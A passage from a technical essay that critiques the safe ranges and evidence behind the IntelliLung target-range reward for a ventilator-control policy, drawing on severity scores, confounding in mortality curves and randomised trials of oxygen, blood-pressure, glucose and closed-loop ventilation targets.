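These matches don't establish where the numbers came from. Yousuf and colleagues mention APACHE II as the basis of an earlier system's reward and cite an ARDS Network trial for its table of PEEP and FiO2 settings, but they don't link either to their ranges. Intensive-care physicians who have worked with both for years could easily arrive at the same numbers from memory.

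The heart-rate range counts a resting rate of 65 as unsafe, although that rate is ordinary in healthy adults and common in people who take beta-blockers. A patient with a rate of 65 loses 1 of the 12 points every hour, while a patient with a rate of 108 loses none. If a patient's heart rate settles from 105 to 65 as pain and fever subside, the score falls from 12/12 to 11/12. APACHE II has the same quirk in a stronger form, since it adds as many points for a heart rate of 65 as for one of 135. NEWS2 adds no points for a rate of 65 and one point for a rate of 108. The IntelliLung policy can't do much about this penalty because it controls only the ventilator, but software that also chose sedatives or beta-blockers could do more.

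The sources differ most on oxygen. For patients on less than 50% oxygen, APACHE II adds 3 points for a PaO2 of 58 mmHg and none for 100. The IntelliLung table gives full marks for 58 and nothing for 100. Both choices suit their purpose. A low PaO2 is a sign of sick lungs, which a severity score should detect, but it can also be acceptable if it allows gentler ventilation. The lower pH limit is less settled than the exact match suggests. Resident 360 gives the pH goal of the ARDSNet strategy as above 7.20–7.30, so a patient at 7.25 may be on target by that account and still lose 2 points.

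### Why a mortality curve does not give a safe range

A designer could set limits from patient records instead of using other people's, by plotting the death rate against each measurement and taking the range where it is lowest as safe. For PaO2, the study that Yousuf and colleagues cite found a U-shaped curve, with more deaths at both ends. But such a curve can appear even when the measurement has no effect on survival.

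Suppose that in one hospital, 10% of moderately ill patients and 40% of severely ill patients die, whatever their PaO2. Severely ill patients often have low readings because their lungs are failing, or high readings because worried staff turn up the oxygen.

| PaO2 | Moderately ill patients | Severely ill patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 300 | 130 | 32.5% |
| Middle | 900 | 300 | 210 | 17.5% |
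| High | 200 | 200 | 100 | 25% |

The death rates form a U, but moving every patient into the middle range would save nobody. This is *confounding*, in which a third factor, here the severity of the illness, affects both the measurement and the outcome. Researchers can correct for it by comparing patients of equal severity, but only as far as the records capture severity, and records rarely include why a nurse was worried.

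Blood pressure and heart rate often collapse in the last hours of life, so very low values are associated with many deaths they didn't cause. Treatment can bias the curve in the other direction. If staff correct every low blood pressure within minutes, patients with low readings may do fairly well, and the curve will make low pressure look harmless, although it is harmless only if staff keep correcting it.

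Even without confounding, somebody still has to decide where the range ends. Suppose that the death rate *m*, in percent, is 20 at the best PaO2, *c*, and 5 percentage points higher at 30 mmHg to either side:

$$m(x) = 20 + 5\left(\frac{x-c}{30}\right)^2$$

The curve doesn't show how many extra deaths are acceptable, so the designer chooses that number. Tolerating one extra death per hundred patients gives a range that extends 13 mmHg either side of *c*, and tolerating two widens it to 19 mmHg either side.

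Data are also too scarce to locate such limits precisely. To distinguish a death rate of 20% from one of 21% by the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% level), researchers need about 25,000 patients in each group. The whole IntelliLung dataset has 12,572. In a sample of that size, chance largely determines where the curve seems to start rising, so the limit would differ in another sample. Researchers who try many cut-points and keep the one with the biggest difference in deaths will also overestimate that difference. A designer who takes a limit from data should at least redraw the sample a few hundred times, repeat the procedure on each new sample and report how far the limit moves.

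### Official thresholds change

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* dates it to a 1994 consensus meeting of European specialists in Versailles, and the final version appeared in 1996. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) note in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that SOFA's designers wanted to describe organ failure, not to predict death.

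The thresholds stayed the same for almost thirty years. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, October 2025) revised them using the views of 60 experts and the records of 3.34 million patients in nine countries. SOFA scores the lungs by the ratio of PaO2 to FiO2, and the thresholds for this ratio changed from 400, 300, 200 and 100 mmHg to 300, 225, 150 and 75 mmHg. A ventilated patient with a ratio of 170 scored 3 points under the old rules and now scores 2.

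The team rescored 289,000 patients from eICU, one of the databases behind IntelliLung. The total score stayed the same for 49% of them, fell for 40% and rose for 11%. The two versions predict death in intensive care about equally well. In a random pair of one patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died has the higher score about 79% of the time with the new version and 77% with the old. Because two different sets of thresholds perform almost equally well, good prediction can't show which set is correct.

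Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues, in *Rationale and Methodological Approach Underlying the Development of the Sequential Organ Failure*, attribute the revised thresholds to three decades of change in drugs, devices and patient outcomes. The revision was not based on finding the exact point where harm begins. Some changes simply spread patients more evenly over the scale. Under the old rules, only 0.9% of patients had exactly 2 points for circulation, compared with 8.9% under the new ones. The revision kept the MAP threshold of 70 mmHg, below which a patient gets at least 1 point.

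Ranzani and colleagues also had mortality curves from about two million patients, but when the statistics conflicted with the experts' view of what counts as organ failure, the protocol gave priority to the experts' view. For instance, white blood cell counts showed a U-shaped relationship with death, but the panel left out the proposed immune score because it judged that the score didn't properly represent immune failure. Using death as the outcome is also open to criticism. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* points out that deaths in intensive care depend partly on a hospital's resources and on when it discharges its patients.

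The limits a reward designer takes from a severity score depend on the score's version. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a simulated environment for testing treatment policies, uses a smoothed SOFA score in its sepsis reward, and anyone who rebuilds such a reward has to know which thresholds it contains. Lobo and colleagues advise researchers to calculate both versions of SOFA side by side for a while. APACHE has also been revised. MSD Manuals' *Critical Care Scoring Systems* dates APACHE III to 1991 and APACHE IV to 2006, and describes the newer versions as more cumbersome and somewhat less popular. The IntelliLung heart-rate range matches a band from APACHE II, which is more than forty years old and two versions behind.

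### Limits for the individual patient

A person with untreated high blood pressure may live for years at 160/90 mmHg. Their mean arterial pressure (MAP) is roughly the lower number plus a third of the difference, or about 113 mmHg. The IntelliLung table gives this patient no point at their usual pressure and the maximum score at a MAP of 62, which is 45% lower. The blood vessels of the brain and kidneys adapt to long-standing high pressure, so a MAP that is adequate for most people may not supply these organs with enough blood in such patients. Randomised trials can test whether a higher target helps them.

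Some patients with chronic lung disease retain carbon dioxide, and too much oxygen can make this worse, so a saturation that is safe for other patients can be too high for them. After users complained that the original alarm score suited these patients badly, the Royal College of Physicians added a second oxygen scale. An SpO2 of 90% adds 3 points on the standard scale and none on the second. An SpO2 of 97% on extra oxygen adds no points for saturation on the standard scale and 3 on the second. The IntelliLung range of 88–96% is a compromise that covers the 88–92% target for these patients but also gives the full reward for readings well above it.

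Their carbon dioxide needs its own limits too. The kidneys of a patient who has retained carbon dioxide for years compensate by keeping more bicarbonate, which neutralises acid. The pH depends on the balance between the two:

$$\text{pH} = 6.1 + \log_{10}\frac{\text{bicarbonate}}{0.03 \times \text{PaCO}_2}$$

A patient whose usual PaCO2 is 65 mmHg and whose bicarbonate is 34 mmol/l has a pH of 7.34. The pH is in range but the PaCO2 is not, so the patient loses 2 points. A policy can recover them by setting the ventilator to lower the PaCO2 to 55, which raises the pH to 7.41. Lowering it to a "normal" 45 would immediately make the blood too alkaline, with a pH of 7.50. If the PaCO2 stays at 55 for days, the kidneys excrete the excess bicarbonate, perhaps until it reaches 28. When the tube comes out and the PaCO2 climbs back to 65, the pH drops to 7.26. The patient is now harder to keep off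 the ventilator, although the hourly score was perfect while the PaCO2 was 55.

One way to handle such cases is to set the limit relative to the patient's own baseline. ARDSNet does this for heart rate during a breathing trial, where a rate above 120% of baseline counts as a sign of distress. The limit is 72 beats per minute for a patient who starts at 60, and 120 for one who starts at 100. The baseline is often hard to find, because the first readings in intensive care come from someone who is already very ill. A usual blood pressure or PaCO2 should come from before the illness, and many records don't go back that far.

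Individual limits also require the state to include the patient characteristics that determine them. The IntelliLung state includes age, sex, weight and height but no diagnoses. If the reward used a higher MAP limit for patients with chronic high blood pressure, patients who look identical in the data would earn different rewards, and the algorithm would learn an average that suits neither group. Wang and colleagues fit separate models of how individual patients respond to treatment but use a single reward function for everyone, so their policy can learn to treat each patient differently but only towards the same targets.

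Some groups of patients need separate limits or none at all, and a designer who copies only the numbers from a clinical score will miss these exceptions. The Royal College of Physicians advises against using NEWS2 for children under 16 or during pregnancy, and warns that it can be unreliable after spinal cord injury, which disturbs the nerves that control heart rate and blood pressure. Lobo and colleagues report that SOFA-2 includes instructions for distinguishing chronic organ failure from a new decline.

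### Recording where each limit came from

A short record for each limit would make most of these problems visible before training starts:

1. Treat the lower and upper limits as separate entries, since they may have different origins.
2. Name the source, with its version and date, and trace it back to the oldest document that gives a reason for the number.
3. State the purpose of the source, such as predicting death or standardising care in a trial.
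4. Describe the patients it covers, the patients it excludes and the kind of reading it uses, such as a single sample or the worst value in a day.
5. Grade the evidence for using the limit as a treatment target. The best grade goes to a limit that a randomised trial has compared with another. Below it come an association with harm after adjustment for severity, agreement among experts, and no known reason.

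The record for IntelliLung might begin as follows. IntelliLung's designers haven't published their sources, so the second column gives only the closest match among the limits discussed above.

| Limit | Closest match | Purpose of that source | Patients | Support from that source for the limit as a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, lower: 70 | APACHE II (1985) | Grading severity | Intensive-care admissions | None |
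| MAP, lower: 60 | None (guidelines use 65, severity scores 70) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| PaO2, upper: 80 | ARDSNet | Uniform care in a trial of breath size | ARDS, with many exclusions | Expert agreement; the trial did not test it |
| PaCO2, upper: 55 | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| pH, lower: 7.30 | ARDSNet; Pennsylvania checklist | Uniform care in a trial; readiness for extubation | ARDS; patients about to leave the ventilator | Expert agreement |

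If the reason for a limit is "unknown", the designer can ask the physicians who chose the number. They may have a good reason that nobody wrote down. If they don't, the designer can leave the range open on that side or move the limit to a point where clinicians agree they would act. For a low heart rate, that point is probably nearer 50 than 70.

The best time to ask specialists for the basis of a limit is while the panel is choosing it. In a Delphi process, each specialist could name the source or experience behind a proposed limit in the first round, before anyone sees the group's answers. If twelve specialists then propose a heart rate limit of 70 and eleven of them cite APACHE II, those eleven proposals rest on the same source and are not independent opinions.

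## What clinical trials show about keeping patients in range

Yousuf and colleagues justify their range score by arguing that oxygen levels and vital signs must stay within safe ranges to prevent adverse outcomes. Randomised trials have tested parts of this causal claim. They randomly assign patients to different targets, such as an oxygen saturation of 90% or 98%, so severity, age and all other factors should be about equal in the two groups. The comparison therefore avoids the confounding that makes mortality curves hard to interpret.

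How much we can learn from a trial depends heavily on its *separation*, the difference between the groups' actual readings. Staff often miss their targets, and we can't learn much from comparing two groups with nearly the same readings. It also depends on the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably consistent with the data. A trial can find "no significant difference" with an interval wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm.

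### When a better reading is not a better outcome

Time in range is a surrogate outcome. A surrogate is useful only if treatments that improve it also reliably improve survival. Evidence that patients with better readings live longer isn't enough to show this.

The standard example of a treatment that improved a measurement but increased deaths comes from cardiology. After a heart attack, patients with many extra heartbeats die more often, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

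The ARDS Network's trial compared ventilation with large and small breaths. On the first day, patients on large breaths had better oxygenation, with an average ratio of PaO2 to FiO2 of 176 mmHg against 158. But 39.8% of them died, compared with 31.0% of those on small breaths. Average PaO2, PaCO2 and pH were inside the IntelliLung ranges in both groups, so the range score would probably not have distinguished the two treatments well.

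### Oxygen targets in ventilated adults

Oxygen is the best-tested part of the IntelliLung table. *Conservative Oxygen Therapy during Mechanical Ventilation in the ICU* (Mackle, Bellomo and colleagues, 2020) reports the ICU-ROX trial, which compared usual care with a strategy that set an alarm at a saturation of 97% and turned the oxygen down towards ordinary air whenever the patient could tolerate it. Patients spent a median of 27 hours above 96% saturation in the conservative group and 49 hours in the usual-care group.

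HOT-ICU directly tested PaO2 targets of 60 and 90 mmHg in patients with severe lung failure. The groups' median PaO2 was about 71 and 93 mmHg, so the lower median was inside the IntelliLung range and the higher one was well above its upper limit of 80. Deaths were almost equal in the two groups. Healio's *Lower oxygenation target for acute hypoxemic respiratory failure does not reduce mortality* (2021) reports that the investigators said their result supported conservative oxygen when compared with the earlier LOCO2 trial.

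Of these trials, LOCO2 should worry a reward designer most. Barrot and colleagues (2020) gave patients with ARDS a PaO2 target of either 55–70 or 90–105 mmHg, and stopped after 205 patients because of safety concerns. By day 90, 44% of the lower group and 30% of the higher group had died, and five patients in the lower group had developed mesenteric ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to the gut. Small trials that stop early often exaggerate effects, and HOT-ICU didn't confirm the harm, but its lower group had a target of 60 mmHg, above the 55 mmHg that LOCO2 allowed.

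The PILOT trial compared oxygen saturation targets of 90%, 94% and 98% in one American hospital's intensive care unit, which switched targets every two months.

*Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients* (Martin, Gould and colleagues, 2025) reports UK-ROX, a much larger trial of 16,500 adults in 97 British intensive care units. Half received the least oxygen that would hold their saturation at 90% (accepted range 88–92%), and the rest received whatever their clinicians thought right. In a sample with hourly data, patients in the conservative group averaged 62.6 hours within 88–92%, compared with 27.2 hours under usual care, and received 29% less supplemental oxygen. They also spent slightly longer below 88% (3.2 hours compared with 2.3).

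The most recent of these trials is LOGICAL, which Hodgson, Mackle and colleagues published in June 2026 as *Conservative Oxygen for Unresponsive Patients after Cardiac Arrest*. Both groups had a default lower limit of 90% for oxygen saturation. The conservative group also had an upper alarm at 95%. The liberal group had no upper limit and always received at least 30% oxygen while on the ventilator.

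| Trial | Patients | Lower target | Higher target | Main outcome, lower v higher | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICU-ROX | 1,000 | SpO2 90–96% | SpO2 from 90%, no upper limit | 21.3 v 22.1 ventilator-free days | −0.3 days (−2.1 to 1.6) |
| LOCO2 | 205 | PaO2 55–70 mmHg | PaO2 90–105 mmHg | 34.3% v 26.5% dead at 28 days | +7.8 points (−4.8 to 20.6) |
| HOT-ICU | 2,928 | PaO2 60 mmHg | PaO2 90 mmHg | 42.9% v 42.4% dead at 90 days | Relative risk 1.02 (0.94 to 1.11) |
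| PILOT | 2,541 | SpO2 90% or 94% | SpO2 98% | 20 or 21 v 21 ventilator-free days | Not significant (P = 0.81) |
| UK-ROX | 16,500 | SpO2 88–92% | Usual care | 35.4% v 34.9% dead at 90 days | +0.7 points, adjusted (−0.7 to 2.0) |
| LOGICAL | 1,840 | SpO2 90–94% | SpO2 from 90%, no upper limit | 38.2% v 39.7% alive with good function at 180 days | Relative risk 0.97 (0.87 to 1.09) |

None of the six trials shows a benefit from the lower target. Judging by the narrow confidence interval in UK-ROX, aiming for 90% oxygen saturation in British intensive care probably saves fewer than one life per hundred patients, if it saves any.

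Data from LOGICAL allow an estimate of how the trial's two groups would have compared on the IntelliLung score. According to Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises intensive-care trials, the median share of hours spent at a saturation of 97% or more was 21% in the conservative group and 53% in the liberal group, a difference of about 32 percentage points. At such readings a patient usually loses all three oxygen items, which make up half of the score. The conservative group would therefore have scored about 0.16 higher per hour, ignoring any hours when oxygen was too low. However, its patients recovered no better, and 43% of them had at least one PaO2 below 60 mmHg, compared with 28% in the liberal group.

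A few trials did find better outcomes with less oxygen. Martin and colleagues cite one in patients with COVID-19 and severely low oxygen, where the lower target gave more days alive without life support, and another in ventilated children, where it reduced a combined measure of death and organ support. They also cite a pooled analysis of 13 trials with 10,632 adults that found no significant difference in deaths. The larger Mega-ROX trial, which includes LOGICAL, has reached 40,000 participants in 137 units across 14 countries, according to MRINZ, the New Zealand institute that leads it. Its main result, on deaths in hospital, does not appear to be out yet.

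The IntelliLung upper limits also have a practical flaw, because they penalize high saturation even when a patient is breathing ordinary air (21% oxygen) and staff cannot reduce the oxygen any further. The UK-ROX protocol let staff switch off the upper alarm at that point. Patients in its conservative group spent an average of 39.7 hours above the target range on ordinary air. Under the IntelliLung score, a recovering patient with a saturation of 97% on ordinary air loses up to 6 points, and the only ventilator changes that could regain them make the lungs work worse, such as lowering PEEP until some air sacs collapse.

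### Three ways to read "no difference"

A saturation of 60% can kill within minutes, so oxygen level matters at least at that extreme, even though the simplest reading of these results is that it doesn't.

More plausibly, both targets were acceptable. Ethics committees don't let researchers assign patients to levels that everyone expects to be harmful, so trials compare moderate targets, and staff then bring the groups' actual levels closer together. In UK-ROX, the average patient had a median PaO2 of 71.5 mmHg under conservative therapy and 79.5 mmHg under usual care. Both are inside the IntelliLung range, but if patients' medians followed a bell curve, about half of the usual-care group and a quarter of the conservative group would have been above its upper limit of 80 mmHg.

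A trial may fail to detect the effect of an 8 mmHg difference in PaO2 even if PaO2 matters a great deal. On the invented mortality curve from the discussion of limits, the death rate is 20% at the best PaO2 and 25% at 30 mmHg to either side. If the best PaO2 is 80 mmHg, the two UK-ROX averages give death rates of 20.4% and 20.0%. A trial would need roughly 160,000 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably. Trials like these can therefore show that risk changes little in the middle of a range, but they provide little evidence about how steeply it rises beyond that.

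This is the best defence of target ranges, and the trial investigators largely agree with it. In MRINZ's *Major International Trial Clarifies Oxygen Therapy After Cardiac Arrest*, Paul Young, who co-led LOGICAL, concludes that avoiding mildly high oxygen is unnecessary but avoiding low or extremely high oxygen is still reasonable. The defence supports wide ranges that exclude only plainly dangerous values, but not an upper PaO2 limit of 80 mmHg, which excludes the level that HOT-ICU's higher-oxygen group reached without extra deaths.

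Finally, effects in different patients may cancel out. If a lower target prevents 3 deaths per 100 patients with one illness and causes 3 per 100 with another, a trial with equal numbers of both will show no overall effect on deaths, although the choice of target matters for everyone in it.

### Do some patients need a different oxygen target?

Buell, Spicer and colleagues looked for this kind of cancellation in *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults* (2024). They trained machine-learning models on 1,682 patients from the PILOT trial to predict how each patient's risk of dying within 28 days would differ between a lower and a higher oxygen target, using information available at enrolment. They then tested the chosen model on 965 patients from the ICU-ROX trial, whose data it had not used, to see whether those predicted to benefit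 from a lower target had done better with one.

The model's predictions for the lower target ranged from a 27 percentage point decrease in a patient's risk of death to a 34 point increase. Acute brain injury was more common among patients who seemed to benefit from lower targets, and sepsis was more common among those who seemed to benefit from higher ones. The team estimated that mortality would have been 6.4 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9) if every patient had received the target the model favoured.

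That would be an enormous gain from adjusting oxygen alone, and later results give some reason for doubt. In ICU-ROX, patients with suspected brain damage from lack of oxygen died less often on conservative oxygen therapy (43% against 59%). LOGICAL tested the same idea in a much larger group, 1,840 patients after cardiac arrest, and the benefit didn't reappear. LOGICAL doesn't directly test the Buell model, because brain damage after cardiac arrest differs from a head injury or a stroke, and the model uses much more than the diagnosis.

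UK-ROX does not settle the question either. Martin and colleagues found no significant variation in the effect by diagnosis, COVID-19 status or ethnic group, though they note that the results for sepsis and COVID-19 leaned in the direction earlier work would predict. Only 363 of their patients had one of the other kinds of acute brain injury, too few to support a conclusion. The team prespecified a machine-learning analysis of individual effects and will report it separately. That analysis should be a far stronger test than the one by Buell and colleagues because it will have about six times as many patients.

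If the individual effects are real, no single oxygen range can be right for all IntelliLung patients. The software can't currently apply separate ranges because its state contains no diagnoses.

### Small differences that mattered in preterm infants

The clearest evidence that a modest change in oxygen target can alter survival comes from trials in babies born before 28 weeks. Too little oxygen can kill these babies, while too much promotes retinopathy of prematurity, an abnormal growth of blood vessels in the eye that can cause blindness. Five trials, designed so that their results could be pooled, compared saturation targets of 85–89% and 91–95%. The investigators hid the assignment by altering the oximeters so that staff in both groups aimed for a displayed reading of 88–92%.

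Askie, Darlow and colleagues (2018) pooled the results for 4,965 infants in the NeOProM analysis, *Association Between Oxygen Saturation Targeting and Death or Disability in Extremely Preterm Infants*. Infants in the lower-target group often had saturations above their target, so the two groups' actual saturations overlapped considerably. The main outcome, death or major disability, occurred in 53.5% of the lower-target group and 51.6% of the higher-target group. The adjusted difference of 1.7 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% interval −1.3 to 4.6).

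The separate outcomes look different:

| Outcome | 85–89% | 91–95% | Better target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 19.9% | 17.1% | Higher |
| Severe necrotising enterocolitis (a dangerous bowel disease) | 9.2% | 6.9% | Higher |
| Treatment for retinopathy | 10.9% | 14.9% | Lower |

About one more infant died for every 36 assigned to the lower saturation target (95% interval for the difference in deaths 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points), but fewer infants were treated for eye disease. Here the harm and the benefit occur in different organs of the same kind of patient. A reward with a single saturation range would hide this tradeoff completely, because whoever sets the limits has already decided how to weigh eye disease against deaths.

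The numbers don't apply to adults, whose retinas have finished growing. But NeOProM shows that moderate targets a few points apart can lead to different outcomes.

### Blood pressure targets inside the same range

The three main blood pressure trials compared targets that all fall within the IntelliLung score's MAP range of 60–109 mmHg, so they all score the same.

*High versus Low Blood-Pressure Target in Patients with Septic Shock* (Asfar et al., 2014) reports the SEPSISPAM trial of 776 French patients. Septic shock is a severe infection in which blood pressure stays low without drugs. Within 28 days, 36.6% of patients with a target of 80–85 mmHg died, compared with 34.0% of those with a target of 65–70 mmHg (hazard ratio 1.07, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.38). Pressures in the lower-target group were mostly 70–75 mmHg, so the trial provides little evidence about keeping patients at 65 mmHg.

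The 65 Trial (Lamontagne and colleagues, 2020) tested a lower blood pressure target in 2,600 British patients aged 65 or over whose blood vessels had widened too far to maintain their pressure. Staff aimed for either 60–65 mmHg or whatever they would normally choose. Average pressures were about 67 and 73 mmHg, respectively. At 90 days, 41.0% of the lower-target group and 43.8% of the usual-care group had died, a difference of −2.9 percentage points (95% interval −6.8 to 1.1). The lower target also reduced exposure to vasopressors.

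The OPTPRESS trial, reported in *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients with septic shock* (Endo and colleagues, 2025), compared mean arterial pressure (MAP) targets of 80–85 and 65–70 mmHg in 518 Japanese patients aged 65 or over. It was stopped early because the higher target appeared harmful. By day 90, 39.3% of patients with the higher target had died, compared with 28.6% of those with the lower (difference 10.7 percentage points, 95% interval 2.6 to 18.9), though early stopping may have inflated the difference. The IntelliLung score gives a full point at either pressure, so it would not distinguish the two groups on MAP alone.

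Many healthy people have a MAP of 82, so OPTPRESS doesn't show that the value itself is dangerous. Patients in the higher group needed more vasopressor to reach it, and the drug may well have caused the harm. Trials of targets test a value together with the treatment that produces it, while a range score measures only the value. OPTPRESS is therefore no reason to penalise a ventilator policy when a patient maintains 82 unaided, and the 65 Trial can't show that lowering a patient's MAP to 62 with high PEEP is safe.

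A personal blood pressure limit makes physiological sense for patients with long-standing high blood pressure, who might be expected to need a higher target, but trial results conflict on whether to raise or lower it. In SEPSISPAM, those on the higher target needed dialysis or a similar treatment for kidney failure less often, though they didn't live longer. In the 65 Trial, patients with chronic high blood pressure seemed to do better on the lower target.

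### Blood sugar: one range with three results

Glucose is the most instructive case for a reward designer, although it isn't in the IntelliLung score. Doctors in many hospitals adopted a normal glucose range as a treatment target, but later trials contradicted the belief that this helped patients.

In 2001 Van den Berghe and colleagues reported that using insulin to hold glucose at 80–110 mg/dl, instead of treating only much higher levels, cut deaths in a Belgian surgical intensive care unit from 8.0% to 4.6%. NICE-SUGAR, *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (2009), then tested almost the same range in 6,104 patients. Glucose averaged 115 mg/dl in patients with a target of 81–108 and 144 mg/dl in those with a target of 180 or less. By day 90, 27.5% of the lower-target group had died, compared with 24.9% of the higher-target group (odds ratio 1.14, 95%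 confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28). Severe low blood sugar, which can injure the brain, affected 6.8% of the lower-target group and 0.5% of the higher-target group.

Gunst and colleagues tested tight glucose control again in the TGC-fast trial, *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU* (2023). Patients in the 2001 Belgian trial had been fed early through a vein, which raises glucose, but doctors had since largely given up that practice. The researchers withheld early intravenous feeding from all 9,230 patients and used a computer algorithm to set insulin doses in the tight-control group. Median morning glucose was 107 mg/dl in that group and 140 mg/dl in the other. This time, tight control made no difference to how soon patients left intensive care (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.96 to 1.04) or to deaths at 90 days (10.5% with tight control, 10.1% without).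 Severe low blood sugar was rare in both groups.

Nearly the same range looked beneficial in 2001, harmful in 2009 and neutral in 2023. The trials differed in feeding, comparison group and how well staff or software could hit the target without overshooting. Safe ranges in a reward need the same caution, because a limit that did well in a trial did so with a particular treatment, and a policy may reach it in a different way.

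### Machines that keep patients in range

Closed-loop ventilators come closest to a bedside test of the idea behind a range score, which is that more time in range leads to better outcomes. They measure the patient continuously and adjust their own settings to keep the readings on target. If the idea is right, patients on these ventilators should recover sooner.

Automated ventilation can almost certainly improve patients' readings. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a commercial ventilator mode, adjusts breathing based on the carbon dioxide in exhaled air, and adjusts oxygen and PEEP based on SpO2. In *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, 24 patients with ARDS spent 78% of the time in the best SpO2 zone under automation and 44% under manual control. Staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments in 48 hours under automation, compared with 17 under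 manual control. But breaths were slightly larger under automation (7.9 ml/kg versus 7.2), a difference that can't be detected from oxygen readings.

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (Sinnige and colleagues, 2026) reports the ACTiVE trial, which tested the same mode. The researchers randomised 1,514 adults in the Netherlands and Switzerland but analysed only 1,201, mostly because the others or their families didn't consent afterwards. Patients had a median of 16.7 ventilator-free days with automation and 16.3 with conventional ventilation (odds ratio 0.91, 95% interval 0.77 to 1.06). Neither deaths nor the duration of ventilation among survivors differed significantly between the groups.

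Ventilation quality, graded by predefined zones, was better with automation. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of the trial, reports that automation had 1.5 times the odds of a more favourable zone, and that the share in the critical zone was 27% with automation and 45% without it. Only 13% of patients had enough data to be included in these figures. Severe low oxygen, a PaO2 below 55 mmHg, was also less common with automation (16.0% against 21.1%), but the difference was no longer significant after the team corrected for testing many outcomes.

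ACTiVE shows that better readings are not proof of benefit, though they may still be useful. The comparison group received careful, protocol-driven care with lung-protective breaths, so automation had little left to improve. About a quarter of the patients were on a ventilator because of neurological problems, and better gas exchange may do little for them. The result could be different in a hospital with fewer trained staff.

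The machine's presets are also more specific than the IntelliLung table. The usual SpO2 target was 92–96%, but it was 88–94% for patients with ARDS and 95–99% for those with brain injury. A patient with a brain injury and a saturation of 98% would have been on target in ACTiVE but would lose the SpO2 points in IntelliLung.

The evidence that automatic control improves readings is even stronger for oxygen in preterm infants. Under manual control, infants spend between 16% and 64% of the time in the target range, according to *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*. In one trial described in *Closed-Loop Automated Oxygen Control in Preterm Infants Receiving Non-Invasive Respiratory Support*, automation raised the share from 33% to 58%. Time with saturation above 95% fell by half, while time below 85% rose from 11% to 14%. A score that weights high and low readings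 equally would count this as a clear success, even though infants spent slightly more time at dangerously low saturation.

Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, then tested whether automation improves infants' outcomes. Their FiO2-C trial enrolled 1,082 infants in 32 units in China and Europe. Death or one of three serious complications of prematurity, affecting the bowel, lungs or eyes, occurred in 39% with automation and 41% without (odds ratio 0.90, 97.5% interval 0.65 to 1.24). Recruitment was poor, and the investigators stopped the trial before reaching the 2,340 infants planned in the protocol, *Effects of closed-loop automatic control of the inspiratory fraction of oxygen*. The interval runs from about ten fewer bad outcomes per hundred infants to five more, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. The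 investigators consider long-term automation safe enough to use for reducing staff workload, which is a good reason to want it even if outcomes stay the same.

### Which IntelliLung limits the trials support

Two of the remaining measurements, including carbon dioxide, have some trial evidence. Eastwood and colleagues (2023) compared PaCO2 targets of 50–55 and 35–45 mmHg in 1,700 patients after cardiac arrest. Neurological recovery was good in 43.5% of patients with the higher target and 44.6% of those with the lower one (relative risk 0.98, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.11). Both targets are inside the IntelliLung range, and the result suggests that the upper part of that range is tolerable, at least in those patients.

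Two small trials in septic shock used beta-blockers to lower fast heart rates to 80–94 beats per minute. In the trial by Morelli and colleagues (2013), which had 154 patients, 49% died with the drug and 81% without it. Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) stopped a similar trial after 126 patients, when 37% had died with the drug and 25% without it. The trials give little guidance on setting a limit at 109, and they did not test whether a rate of 65 is a problem.

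| Limit | Most relevant evidence | What it means for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| SpO2 and SaO2, lower: 88% | UK-ROX | Compatible with it, on average |
| SpO2 and SaO2, upper: 96% | ICU-ROX, PILOT, LOGICAL | No benefit from staying below 97% |
| PaO2, lower: 55 mmHg | LOCO2, HOT-ICU | Doubtful in ARDS; 60 has better support |
| PaO2, upper: 80 mmHg | HOT-ICU | Contradicted as a point where harm begins |
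| MAP, lower: 60 mmHg | 65 Trial | Compatible with it in older patients on vasopressors |
| MAP, upper: 109 mmHg | None | Untested |
| PaCO2, upper: 55 mmHg | Eastwood and colleagues | Values up to 55 tolerable after cardiac arrest; higher ones untested |
| PaCO2, lower: 28 mmHg | None | Untested |
| pH, both limits | None as a ventilation target | Untested |
| Heart rate, both limits | Two small beta-blocker trials | Unsettled above, untested below |

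The upper oxygen limits have the most evidence against them and also affect the score most. A designer could raise the upper PaO2 limit to a level that clinicians agree is excessive, perhaps 120 or 150 mmHg, and apply it only while the patient is receiving more than 21% oxygen. The designer could also remove the upper saturation limits, since the PaO2 limit would cover excess oxygen. The policy would still be rewarded for turning down a plainly excessive oxygen supply, but not for lowering a patient's saturation from 97% to 95%.

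## Choosing the weights

Each weight in a target-range reward sets how much one variable counts relative to the others. In the IntelliLung table, PaO2 has a weight of 2 and MAP has a weight of 1, so one hour with PaO2 out of range lowers the score as much as two hours with MAP out of range. Only the ratios between the seven weights affect the score, because the formula divides by their total.

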